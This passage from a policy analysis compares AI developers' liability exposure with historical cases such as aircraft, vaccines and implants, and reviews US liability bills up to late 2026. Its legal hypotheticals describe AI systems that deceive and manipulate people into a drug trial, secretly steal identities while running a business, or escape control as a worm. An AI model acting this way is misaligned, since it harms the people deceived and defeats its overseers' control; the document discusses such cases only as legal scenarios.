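| DTP vaccine at its 1986 list price | About 70 percent (roughly $8 of $11.40) | Supply continued |
| Teflon for jaw implants | Over 10,000 times the total revenue | DuPont stopped supplying makers of permanent implants |

The aircraft figures include claims over aircraft built years earlier, and they combine costs and prices from slightly different years. Even so, the liability burden on makers was much heavier when they closed production lines than in 1979. The 1986 vaccine price suggests that buyers will pay very high liability costs if they have no alternative. Buyers of DTP had little choice because schools required it, whereas pilots could buy used aircraft instead of new ones.

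AI companies usually report annualised revenue, which scales up a recent period to a full year. Forlini (2026) puts OpenAI's at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 (*OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*), and Ehsan (2026) puts Anthropic's at $81 billion (*Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). A liability cost of 7 percent of revenue would be $3.5 billion a year at OpenAI and $5.7 billion at Anthropic. At 60 percent, the level at which aircraft makers gave up, it would be $30 billion and $49 billion.

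Profits would disappear long before that. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 15 percent. That margin amounts to a profit of about $10 billion a year, before share-based pay and some charitable costs. With those costs included, the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge tied to the rising value of its convertible notes. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion this year and has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If OpenAI could spend all of that money, it would last nearly three years at the current rate, and payouts of $5 billion a year would shorten this by about three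 and a half months.

Payouts below about $3 billion a year would be an ordinary cost of business for either company. Somewhere between $5 billion and $10 billion a year, they would start to affect prices and worry investors. OpenAI would have to pay about $30 billion a year to be in the position of the aircraft makers in the mid-1980s. An extremely large mass tort would fall in the lowest range. Johnson & Johnson faces 68,914 federal claims over talcum powder. If OpenAI faced as many and paid $100,000 for each, it would owe $6.9 billion, which spread over five years is less than 3 percent of its present annual revenue.

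However, these totals are a poor guide to individual products. DuPont could easily afford the roughly $4 million a year it spent defending implant lawsuits, but it left the implant market because that market was worth almost nothing to it. A developer deciding whether to offer companion chat to teenagers will likewise compare the cost of lawsuits with the revenue from teenagers.

### Old conversations and published weights

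A model that runs on its developer's own computers has a short liability tail, because the developer can change it for every user at once or switch it off. Beech had no such control over the thousands of Bonanzas it had sold. Claims over past conversations remain, as Character.AI found after it stopped serving minors, but no new ones build up, and time limits for suing eventually bar most of the old ones.

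One exception is work that stays in use after the developer retires the model. For example, companies use AI models to write software, and a security flaw in that software could cause losses years later. Claims for these losses would be hard to bring, since the injured person would have to trace the flaw to the model and show that the company using the code was not mainly to blame.

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, exposes the developer to claims for much longer. Anyone with a copy can run the model, and the developer cannot recall it, so each release adds to the stock of units in service, like another year's production of aircraft. In some ways the developer is worse off than Cessna was, because aircraft have registered owners and compulsory annual inspections, while nobody keeps a register of downloaded models. A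 developer that gives its weights away also has no sale proceeds to set aside for future claims.

Other differences favour the developer. Users often retrain the model or remove its safeguards, so the developer can blame them, and a victim may never learn which model was involved. Product liability may not apply either. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan lists open-source release among the activities that mark the limits of product liability's scope, and prefers negligence as the main basis for claims.

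A developer that stops publishing weights still faces claims over copies already in circulation, so the risk of such claims gives it no reason to abandon AI, though it is a reason to keep the next model private. So far the risk has not deterred the richest companies. Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in December 2026, according to Forlini. The main injury suits have concerned hosted chatbots, so developers do not yet have a verdict they could use to estimate what claims over published weights might cost.

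### Risky uses go and the model stays

General-purpose models resemble DuPont's plastic in that one product serves thousands of uses, of which a few are dangerous. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, give a simple model of how liability affects a company's choices in such a field. A technology earns an expected profit b and injures someone with probability r, and each injury costs the company H. Its net profit is b − rH. If the company now uses technology O and could develop a new one, N, the effort it puts into N is:

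x = (b of N − b of O) + (r of O − r of N) × H

Here the research effort x is also the chance that the research succeeds. Suppose the new technology would earn 0.6 and the old one earns 0.4. If the injury risk is 0.1 for the new technology and 0.3 for the old one, raising H from 0 to 1 doubles the effort from 0.2 to 0.4. If the risks are swapped, the same increase in H reduces the effort from 0.2 to zero.

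The formula also implies that liability matters most for technologies whose advantage is small. A new product that is far more profitable than the old one will go ahead unless it is extremely dangerous. For AI developers, general assistants and coding tools are products of this kind. A chatbot that discusses symptoms with patients, or one that plays a character for children, may earn too little to justify the same risk. If the formula is right, developers will drop or restrict such uses and keep the underlying model, as Character.AI and Meta have done for teenagers.

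In their study of implants, Galasso and Luo name two circumstances in which large suppliers are most likely to withdraw from risky uses: when the amount of harm is hard to predict, and when many of their customers are small companies that would go bankrupt if they lost in court. They think AI and robotics could meet both conditions. They also explain that a supplier's size can make it more likely to leave, because if plaintiffs sue whoever has the most money, a supplier with a larger business elsewhere attracts more suits over its sales to a small, risky market. Google's settlement over an app that it said it had neither designed nor managed fits this pattern.

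Suppliers can also withdraw even when nobody has sued them. Galasso and Luo's Brookings paper *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies* cites the Medtronic executive Paul Citron, who said that some established computer chip makers had refused to supply chips for implants. A cloud provider could likewise refuse to serve an AI developer, though chip makers and cloud companies earn far more from AI than they could have earned from pacemakers.

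The developer of a hosted model has options that DuPont lacked. According to the Brookings essay, plastic suppliers stopped selling to all implant makers because they could not tell the safe ones from the dangerous ones. An AI developer deals directly with its business customers and has records of how they use the model, so it can charge hospitals more, ask for evidence of testing, or close one customer's account. It is therefore more likely to respond first by raising prices and tightening contracts than by withdrawing from medicine altogether.

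In court, though, an AI developer is in a weaker position than DuPont, whose Teflon was only a raw material until Vitek made it into a joint implant. A language model produces the advice itself, so its developer will find it harder to blame the company that built the app.

The revenue at stake also differs. If OpenAI earned the same share of its revenue from medicine as polymer makers did from implants, it would earn $2.5 million a year from medicine, less than some single verdicts. Medicine and law are surely worth much more than that to AI developers, which gives them a reason to stay in those markets and defend themselves. Child users are probably the closest match to implants, because they bring in little revenue and juries sympathise with their families.

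### Benefits that nobody pays for

Vaccines were vulnerable to liability costs partly because their makers paid for the injuries but could not charge for the protection vaccination gave to other people. Ramakrishnan sees a similar problem in AI. If a model finds a security flaw in a widely used operating system, everyone who runs that system is safer, but only one customer has paid. A developer that was strictly liable for all the harm its models caused would pay for all the damage from hacking but receive only part of the value of better defences. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it lets a court consider the benefits to everyone when deciding whether the developer took reasonable care.

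Competition also lets customers keep much of the value. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. A company under that pressure cannot easily add liability costs to its prices unless its rivals face them too. The condition still applies less to AI than to vaccines, since a business that buys a coding assistant gets most of the benefit itself and will pay for it.

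### Proving what the model caused

Some real injuries will never lead to a claim because the victim can't trace the cause. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never discover that AI was involved, let alone which company's system it was. In these cases liability is too weak, as it was in the early decades of asbestos.

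Like Bendectin, a popular chatbot can be blamed for misfortunes that would have happened anyway. Suppose 100 million Americans use one. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so roughly 14,000 users would die that way even if the chatbot had no effect. If lawyers found a troubling conversation in one in 20 of these cases, and the developer paid $5 million for each case they found, the total would be $3.5 billion a year, or 7 percent of OpenAI's revenue.

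Chat records make this less likely than it was with a pill or a vaccine. They may show that a model urged a user to seek help, or that it helped the user plan a death, so a court can separate strong claims from weak ones without relying entirely on statistics. They could also make the strong claims much more expensive, because a jury that reads a chat in which the model helped plan a death may add punitive damages.

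### Harm that users could prevent

Pilots flew more carefully after they lost the right to sue, which suggests that some responsibility should stay with whoever can avoid the accident. Users of AI also differ in how carefully they check its answers, and some set out to misuse it. Galasso and Luo expect responsibility to move towards producers as machines become more autonomous. They argue that in the meantime users need a reason to train and pay attention, because otherwise surgeons who operate with robots, for example, might not prepare for a breakdown.

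Wentworth (2023), in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, would make manufacturers liable even for deliberate misuse. He argues that when a product has many users, some will certainly misuse it, and only the designer can reduce misuse among all of them. He answers the concern that liability would drive products off the market by saying "Liability Is Not A Ban". A railway that must pay for crops burned by its sparks will keep running if its trains are worth more than the crops, and should close if they are not. Similarly, he argues, AI companies would raise prices a little to cover the harm from faked images and would work harder to prevent it.

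Critics replied in the comments that an intelligent attacker can adapt to any safeguard, so the user can prevent malice far more cheaply than the maker can. The historical cases raise a different problem, since Merrell Dow gave up a useful drug because of the cost of defending and insuring it, although it later won its most important cases. Wentworth says his argument fails if courts award punitive damages, and American courts do award them. His railway example is a reasonable guide to AI products with large profits and modest claims, but a bad guide to products for which a single trial costs more than a year's sales.

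Users' mistakes can also lead manufacturers to make a product safer, even when the manufacturers aren't held liable. In 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had changed a CT scanner's settings and then given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation. The Brookings essay reports that the FDA found no breach of its rules by the scanners' makers, and that courts cleared them. But the press coverage frightened patients and doctors. Patent applications for radiation safety more than doubled relative to those for other work on such machines, and the makers revived a slower imaging method that needed a much lower dose. The scanners stayed on sale. AI developers may respond similarly to publicity where customers can see the danger and compare products.

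### Rivals and substitutes

Bendectin had one maker and DTP had three commercial suppliers, so the supply could end if just a few companies withdrew. A new vaccine supplier would have needed a factory and a federal licence. Businesses can choose among AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, and many could switch quickly. Even if one leading developer stopped serving a particular use, the buyer would probably find another.

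That protection is weaker if the same ruling threatens every American developer, as the law did with aircraft makers. Buyers might then turn to foreign companies or to already published weights. An American court can do little to a foreign developer with no assets in the United States, and published weights keep working even if their maker has closed. Smaller suppliers might also fill the gap, though the Brookings essay warns that they could charge more and vary in quality. If liability drove the largest developers out of medical advice, patients could probably still get it from AI, but perhaps from models whose makers have less money to lose and less reason to test them.

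### An industry that is still growing

Most of the makers that blamed liability for leaving were in shrinking or barely profitable markets. AI developers are in the opposite position, and as their revenue grows, claims for past harm take up a smaller share of it. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, so a $1 billion bill for harm done in the earlier quarter would fall from 71 percent of quarterly revenue to 6 percent. At Cessna, claims grew relative to revenue because old aircraft kept generating them while sales collapsed.

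This advantage lasts only as long as the growth. OpenAI's annualised revenue had not risen for two months by the end of November 2026, and the company was struggling to raise $20 billion from investors. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts its operating loss in the last quarter at $13.5 billion. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, and would owe much of that even if customers left. An AI company with falling sales, fixed costs and a backlog of suits would look much like an aircraft maker in 1983. If it then withdrew a product, it would probably blame lawsuits, and outsiders would again find it hard to tell how much the lawsuits had contributed.

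### Harm to strangers

People who flew in light aircraft or received vaccines had usually chosen the product, directly or through a doctor. An AI system can injure people who have never used one. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a computer worm that a developer's researchers ask a model to write as a test. The worm escapes and damages millions of machines. Its victims, like those of an oil spill, are not customers, which strengthens the case for liability. If lawsuits ended a service that mainly helped criminals attack strangers, that would be a good outcome.

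Because the harm can fall on strangers, claims against an AI developer are also not proportional to its sales. A vaccine maker could expect injuries roughly in proportion to the doses it sold and adjust its price. One free AI account could lead to an attack that costs billions, so the developer has no natural unit, like a dose, over which to spread the cost.

### Disasters too large to pay for

No company can lose more than it has. Suppose a developer runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. If the company is worth $1.5 trillion, about what investors valued Anthropic at when it went public, its shareholders' expected loss is only $1.5 billion a year. A precaution that removed the risk for $5 billion a year would prevent twice as much expected harm as it cost, but the shareholders would be worse off paying for it.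 Judges may further weaken the incentive to take precautions, because they sometimes limit damages that they consider enormous or impossible to bound, as van der Merwe and colleagues note.

In its October 2026 IPO filing, Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (reported in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that a catastrophe could cost more than insurers can cover (reported in Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Congress faced this problem with nuclear power in 1957 and capped the industry's liability at the insurance available. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues 2025) points out that the cap does not limit the harm itself.

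The cost of even a smaller disaster could depend heavily on how a court valued a life. In the comments on Wentworth's post, readers argued about whether his rule would have bankrupted Boeing after the attacks of 11 September 2001. One multiplied about 3,000 deaths by a typical life insurance payout of $150,000 and got roughly half a billion dollars, which Boeing could have afforded. Another cited talcum powder verdicts of about $25 million a death, which would bring the total to $75 billion, or one and a half times OpenAI's annual revenue.

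Liability could therefore lead an AI developer to abandon a useful health tool that earns a few million dollars, yet barely affect its decision to train a model that might cause a disaster. Among the historical cases, only asbestos comes close to such a disaster, and there too the liability costs exceeded what many of the companies owned.

A serious accident could still hurt developers that had nothing to do with it. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning to shareholders that an incident involving any frontier AI could damage its business. This risk gives each company some reason to want its rivals to be careful, but no way to ensure that they are.

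### Law that the courts have not settled

A vaccine maker in 1975 could not know which states would follow *Reyes*. AI developers face more basic uncertainty, because courts have yet to decide whether software is a product and when a developer must pay for what a criminal did with its model. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ, as they already do over whether gun makers are liable for shootings. Warnings from the industry's own experts could help plaintiffs show that misuse was foreseeable, and a company usually escapes liability for misuse it could not have foreseen. Courts will answer these questions slowly, since most cases settle before a ruling.

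Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing new dangers, since the results could become evidence against them. Aircraft makers destroyed old engineering records for a similar reason. The lack of such information could do more harm in AI, where governments and the public depend heavily on developers to discover what a model can do.

Kierans and colleagues take the more hopeful view that thorough safety records protect a careful company in court. Such records could plausibly help or hurt a company, and which effect is stronger depends on what the rest of the industry does. Courts treat ignoring normal safety practice as strong evidence of negligence, so once most developers test for a danger, a company that skips the test takes a legal risk. When nobody yet tests for a danger, the first company to do so has more to lose than the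 others.

### Who would leave first

Small AI companies, and businesses that build products on other companies' models, are more likely to leave the market than the largest developers. Galasso and Luo explain that big firms can pay claims from their own funds and offer better guarantees to their business partners. Small firms need insurance, which may be expensive or unavailable while insurers have little data on accidents. The six largest implant firms cut their patenting least, which supports this explanation.

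There are good replies to this argument. A company with few assets has less to lose and may stay in a market that a rich one leaves, as the smaller breast implant makers did in 1992. Plaintiffs also prefer defendants who can pay, which draws suits towards the model developer. And large developers may protect their customers. According to Sellers, Anthropic has promised to cover certain legal costs for some customers, with no upper limit, whereas implant suppliers made their customers promise to cover the suppliers. But such promises often concern copyright, and a developer might be less willing to cover claims over deaths.

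The replies are strongest for start-ups with no assets to protect. They are weaker for a hospital, a school publisher or an established software company, which has assets to lose, earns most of its money elsewhere and can decline to offer an AI product. These businesses are in DuPont's position, though they are customers rather than suppliers. Their withdrawal would attract little notice and might not make anyone safer. A patient whose hospital cancels a carefully tested symptom checker can still put the same question to a general chatbot.

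## Proposals to limit or extend AI liability, and their historical models

Congress and the states can make liability more or less likely to drive AI products off the market. Most proposals to limit or extend AI liability borrow from an older American law or legal rule.

### Exemptions for new technologies

In February 2025, Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that innovative American technologies have often had little exposure to lawsuits, citing COVID vaccines, SpaceX's rocket launches, mobile phone towers and internet platforms. Ordinary software has also had little exposure, without any special law, because courts mostly hear injury claims over physical harm, lawyers have struggled to say what a careful programmer would do, and users accept contracts that disclaim the maker's liability. Ball thinks software has driven American growth for at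 least two decades, and he fears that lawsuits could end that growth.

These industries thrived with limited liability, but they also had other advantages. For instance, governments ordered COVID vaccines in advance. Congress also attached conditions to some of the protections. Rocket companies must carry up to $500 million in insurance against injuries to the public, and people injured by COVID vaccines can apply to a federal fund, although few succeed. By contrast, Section 230, part of a 1996 law, protects internet platforms from liability for what their users post and gives injured people nothing in return.

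Ball does not expect AI to keep the protection from liability that software has had, and he isn't sure it should. Judges created strict liability without legislation, and they could extend it to AI the same way. He suggests two compromises. Developers could accept a regulator like the FDA in exchange for firm limits on lawsuits. Or an industry body could write safety standards, and companies that met them would be protected from lawsuits. A start-up could ignore the standards and rely on its insurance instead.

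Both compromises depend on the quality of the standards. Regulators knew for decades that Beech's V-tail Bonanza had a weak tail but did not require a repair. A rule protecting every company that satisfied its regulator would probably have blocked the verdict that led to a repair.

Ball's more ambitious idea is to return to contracts. AI systems acting for the developer and the customer would negotiate who pays for which harms, so a florist might get generous coverage and a hospital much less. Developers that took part would gain protection from injury suits. A reader objected in the comments that the main dispute is over harm to strangers, who have no contract with the developer. Ball would let contracts include compensation for strangers, but they would have no say in the terms. He also accepts that contracts would not suit catastrophes.

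### One national rule

Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI law at the University of Texas, is more concerned with which government makes the rules, and he supported a federal moratorium on state AI regulation. According to *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025), he fears that differing state liability rules would hold back innovation and hurt small developers most. He also thinks it is too early to apply existing injury law while norms for using AI are still forming, and that judges and state governments lack the expertise to apply it consistently.

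The vaccine cases support his argument. Vaccine makers sold nationwide, so they had to plan for the harshest state's liability rule, and large companies could afford that better than small ones.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, replies that the basic principles of negligence hardly vary between states. He adds that strict liability would give developers no list of state requirements to follow, because they would pay for the harm they cause whatever precautions they took. This would simplify compliance, but developers would still face different juries and different limits on damages. The vaccine cases also show that states can disagree about a maker's duties even when they start from the same principles.

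Weil's better objection is that a moratorium would remove state rules without replacing them with a federal one. The vaccine Act, by contrast, gave families a fund when it restricted their suits. The House passed a ten-year moratorium in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

### Strict liability and penalties for near misses

Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should extend liability much further by treating the development of frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Someone who blasts or keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries that result, however careful they were.

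Weil argues that courts ask narrow questions in negligence cases. If someone driving a large SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to ask similarly whether an AI developer ran the standard safety tests, not whether it should have released the model at all. Those tests may be inadequate because nobody yet knows how to make such models reliably safe.

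Strict liability cannot deter a disaster that would bankrupt the developer or destroy the courts, so Weil proposes punitive damages after near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, cannot recruit enough people honestly, and manipulates others into joining. Some suffer serious side effects and sue. The injuries are small enough to compensate, but the system has shown that it will deceive people to reach a goal, and a more capable system might do so on a much larger scale. The court would make the company pay for both the injuries and the larger risk.

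The size of the penalty depends on how often near misses occur. In the earlier example, a $10 trillion disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. If 1,000 near misses occur for every disaster, the company can expect one a year, and a $10 billion penalty each time would cover the risk. If only ten occur for every disaster, each penalty would have to be $1 trillion, which would bankrupt almost any company. Weil accepts that his plan fails if near misses are rare, and would then consider requiring government approval before release.

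The Constitution is another obstacle to Weil's penalties, because the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the victim's compensation. Someone awarded $1 million for an injury could therefore expect at most about $9 million more in punitive damages, not $10 billion. Judges may consider harm that nearly happened, but Weil's penalties would require them to go much further than usual.

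Weil argues that his rules would not stop innovation, because the developer of a technology worth more than its risks can afford to pay for the harm it causes. That holds for blasting companies, which have operated under strict liability for decades, but their accidents are small enough to insure and nearly all the benefit goes to customers who pay for it. It is less certain for an AI tool that, like a vaccine, mostly benefits people who never pay for it.

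### Negligence with two additions

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, makes this point about unpaid benefits in his defence of negligence. He also values its breadth, since the duty to take reasonable care applies even when a developer causes harm while using a model internally or lets thieves steal its weights. Product liability may not apply in those cases because it covers products that a company sells or distributes.

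Ramakrishnan admits that negligence law has gaps. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, or its chatbot has sexual conversations with a child who then suffers severe distress, the victim might have no claim, because courts generally don't award damages for carelessly causing purely financial or emotional harm. He would give developers a duty to take care that their models don't do things that would be serious wrongs if a person did them.

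He would also let a jury infer carelessness from the fact that a model clearly malfunctioned. Someone whose relative died after a chatbot encouraged suicide would then not need an expert to identify the developer's mistake. Courts already allow this inference for some defective products, and it addresses the difficulty of proving carelessness that led judges to adopt strict liability for factory goods in the 1960s.

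With these changes, negligence would come close to strict liability for the most shocking failures but leave developers more protection in other cases. The main weakness is that a stranger injured by a careful developer's model would still receive no compensation. Ramakrishnan does not expect any liability rule to be enough by itself, and calls for government or independent experts to check how developers investigate and reduce risks.

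### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies were unwilling to build nuclear power plants if a single accident could ruin them. Insurers offered only $60 million of coverage. The Act required operators of large plants to buy that amount, promised up to $500 million more in federal money, and capped total liability for an accident at the combined $560 million.

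Congress has since replaced most of the federal money with the industry's own. Compensation for an accident at a commercial plant now comes from two sources:

1. Private insurance of $500 million, which the operator must buy for each site.
2. An industry pool. If the insurance runs out, the owners of all the country's large reactors, about 95 of them, must each pay up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments.

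Together these provide more than $16 billion. The operator owes nothing beyond that, although Congress has promised to consider further help for victims. Federal courts hear the cases, and after a major accident operators give up most of their defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. The government still covers the contractors that run its own nuclear sites. In 2024 Congress extended the Act for 40 years. Its largest test so far was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, for which insurers paid about $71 million.

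Critics call the cap a hidden subsidy because operators pay nothing towards losses above it. The size of the subsidy depends on the probability of a severe accident, which nobody can measure well. Suppose an accident would cost $100 billion, about $84 billion of it above the cap. If each reactor has a 1-in-100,000 chance of such an accident each year, the subsidy is worth $840,000 per reactor per year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it is worth $8.4 million. Published estimates differ even more. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated about $22 million per reactor per year in 1990, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008.

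Supporters can reply that bankruptcy would limit what victims received anyway. A utility with $1 billion in assets could not pay $16 billion, so the pool may leave victims better off than unlimited liability would. The pool also gives each operator a financial reason to care about safety at the others' plants. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up an institute that inspects its members' plants.

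Ball suggests collective insurance, modeled on the nuclear industry's, as a possible long-term answer to catastrophic AI risks once people understand them better. Such a pool would be harder to build for AI because there are few frontier developers. If six of them had to provide $16 billion, each would owe about $2.7 billion for a disaster that a rival might have caused. That would give them a strong reason to inspect one another, but they would be reluctant to show competitors how their models work. The $16 billion would also cover less than 0.2 percent of a $10 trillion disaster.

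Weil rejects the nuclear liability cap as a model for AI. He argues that a cap makes sense if liability is meant to compensate victims, but not if it is meant to prevent disasters. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe and can enforce the necessary rules, so safety does not depend on the threat of lawsuits. Nobody has comparable rules for frontier AI. He also notes that capped liability combined with detailed regulation almost entirely stifled nuclear power, so a cap alone does not guarantee that an industry will grow.

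### What a fund, a supplier exemption or a time limit would do

Congress could set up a fund for AI injuries like the one for childhood vaccines. Users would pay for it through a tax on AI services. If the fund made 2,000 awards a year at the vaccine programme's average of about $394,000, it would need about $790 million a year, or 0.6 percent of the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramakrishnan cites a broader proposal by Jin Yoshikawa for public insurance that would replace most lawsuits over AI injuries.

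Such a tax would probably not drive any product off the market, but careful and careless developers would pay the same rate. Congress could charge more for models that cause more injuries, and could also let the fund recover its money from a negligent developer, as the government could from makers of swine flu vaccine in 1976. Deciding whom to pay would be harder. The health department has an injury table for vaccines, but nobody could write one for suicides among chatbot users. A fund would work best for harms that can be traced to a model through records.

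A supplier exemption would protect a company whose chips, computing or model another business used to build a product. The business that sold the product would pay, or the victim would bear the loss if that business went bankrupt. This is reasonable for chip makers and cloud companies, which resemble sellers of bulk plastic and can do little to prevent a chatbot's mistakes, but a model's developer can do a great deal to prevent them. If the law exempted the developer, it could license its model to companies with no assets and lose little when they harmed people.

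A statute of repose that ran from a model's release would do little for developers of hosted models, whose liability tail is already short, but it would matter more for developers who publish weights. Suppose a published model causes $1 million of harm a year for ten years. With a three-year limit, the developer would count only $3 million of the $10 million when deciding whether to publish. Victims would bear the other $7 million unless they could recover it from whoever used the model. Pilots flew more carefully after losing the right to sue aircraft makers, but a victim of AI-assisted fraud may have had no dealings with the model and no way to avoid the harm.

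### Bills in Congress

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The AI LEAD Act would do the most to extend product liability. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025 after parents told a Senate hearing how chatbots had harmed their children. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* quotes Hawley comparing AI to a defective toy car, for which parents can already sue the maker. The bill would classify AI systems as products nationwide, settling the question that *Garcia* left open.

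Under the bill, people could sue a developer over a careless design, an inadequate warning, a broken promise or a product that was unreasonably dangerous when sold. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, notes that a court could treat a breach of a safety law as a defect. It also describes limits on the developer's strict liability if the business using the system made a major unauthorised change. These limits are a narrow version of the supplier exemption. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes the bill as a minimum level of protection that would override state law only where the two conflict.

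Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general would have four years to sue. The National Law Review warns that the Act would also cover harm that occurred before it passed. Retroactive coverage would compensate people already injured, but it could not make past conversations safer. It would also expose developers to old claims like those that burdened Piper, and small companies would have the most trouble surviving them.

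Senators Peter Welch, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent, joined as sponsors in March 2026. The bill was still with the Judiciary Committee in June, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. Durbin leaves the Senate in January, so a new version will need another Democrat to lead it.

Lawmakers made other proposals after AI agents broke into real computer systems in 2026. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with criminal as well as civil penalties, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Hawley disagrees with much of his party and the White House on this issue, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports. In October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the CLAIM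 Act, which would make it easier for third parties, who would have no say in Ball's contracts, to sue developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

Other legislators prefer duties that the government would enforce. In September senators were discussing a duty of care under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A March draft from Republican senator Marsha Blackburn combines a duty of care with product liability. It would override some state rules but let states adopt stronger protections, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping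 Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

### The Illinois shield

SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham filed in Illinois in February 2026, would instead protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms", defined as incidents that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and it must have published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could also qualify by accepting EU safety requirements or signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

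OpenAI supported the bill, saying it would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) also quotes two law professors who criticized the bill. Weil called its approach "pretty indefensible", and Anat Lior of Drexel University said that proving intent would be very hard. Lior added that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on the defendant's state of mind.

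The best argument for a shield is that developers cannot insure against a catastrophe and might therefore withhold useful models. Price-Anderson addressed the same worry, but it made the industry pay billions before the cap applied. SB 3444 would not require this. Under the bill, a developer that carelessly injured 99 people would owe damages to all of them, but one that injured 100 might owe nothing. Ball's safe harbour would also require more of developers than SB 3444, because they would have to meet safety standards. Munis reports that SB 3444 has no means of enforcing the published plan.

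The bill's chances were poor from the start. The Secure AI Project, which opposed it, said that 90 percent of people it polled in Illinois were against exempting AI companies from liability (Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026)). The legislature's last recorded step on the bill is a committee deadline of 24 April 2026. In June the legislature passed a different bill, SB 315, and sent it to the governor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 315's requirement for yearly independent audits from 2028 and its penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general enforces the law, and injured people gain no new right to sue.

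Other states have widened liability, mainly to protect users of companion chatbots. California now lets people sue over some injuries from these products and bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted by itself. Rhode Island's SB 358, which Weil helped design, concerns harm to people other than the user. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable business, and it secretly steals people's identities through fake emails. If neither the user nor any company that modified the model could have foreseen this, the developer would be liable. The victim would only have to show that the agent's conduct would have been wrongful if a person had done it.

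### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would need to persuade a federal court (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

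Anthropic's draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier models, including Illinois's SB 315, but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Both would override much the same state laws, but the FRONTIER Act would set standards for the companies' outside evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

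This last provision could affect lawsuits against OpenAI. Some of the states suing the company want courts to restrict its development of self-improving models, and the draft might block such an order even if the states won. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and would probably make these orders harder to get.

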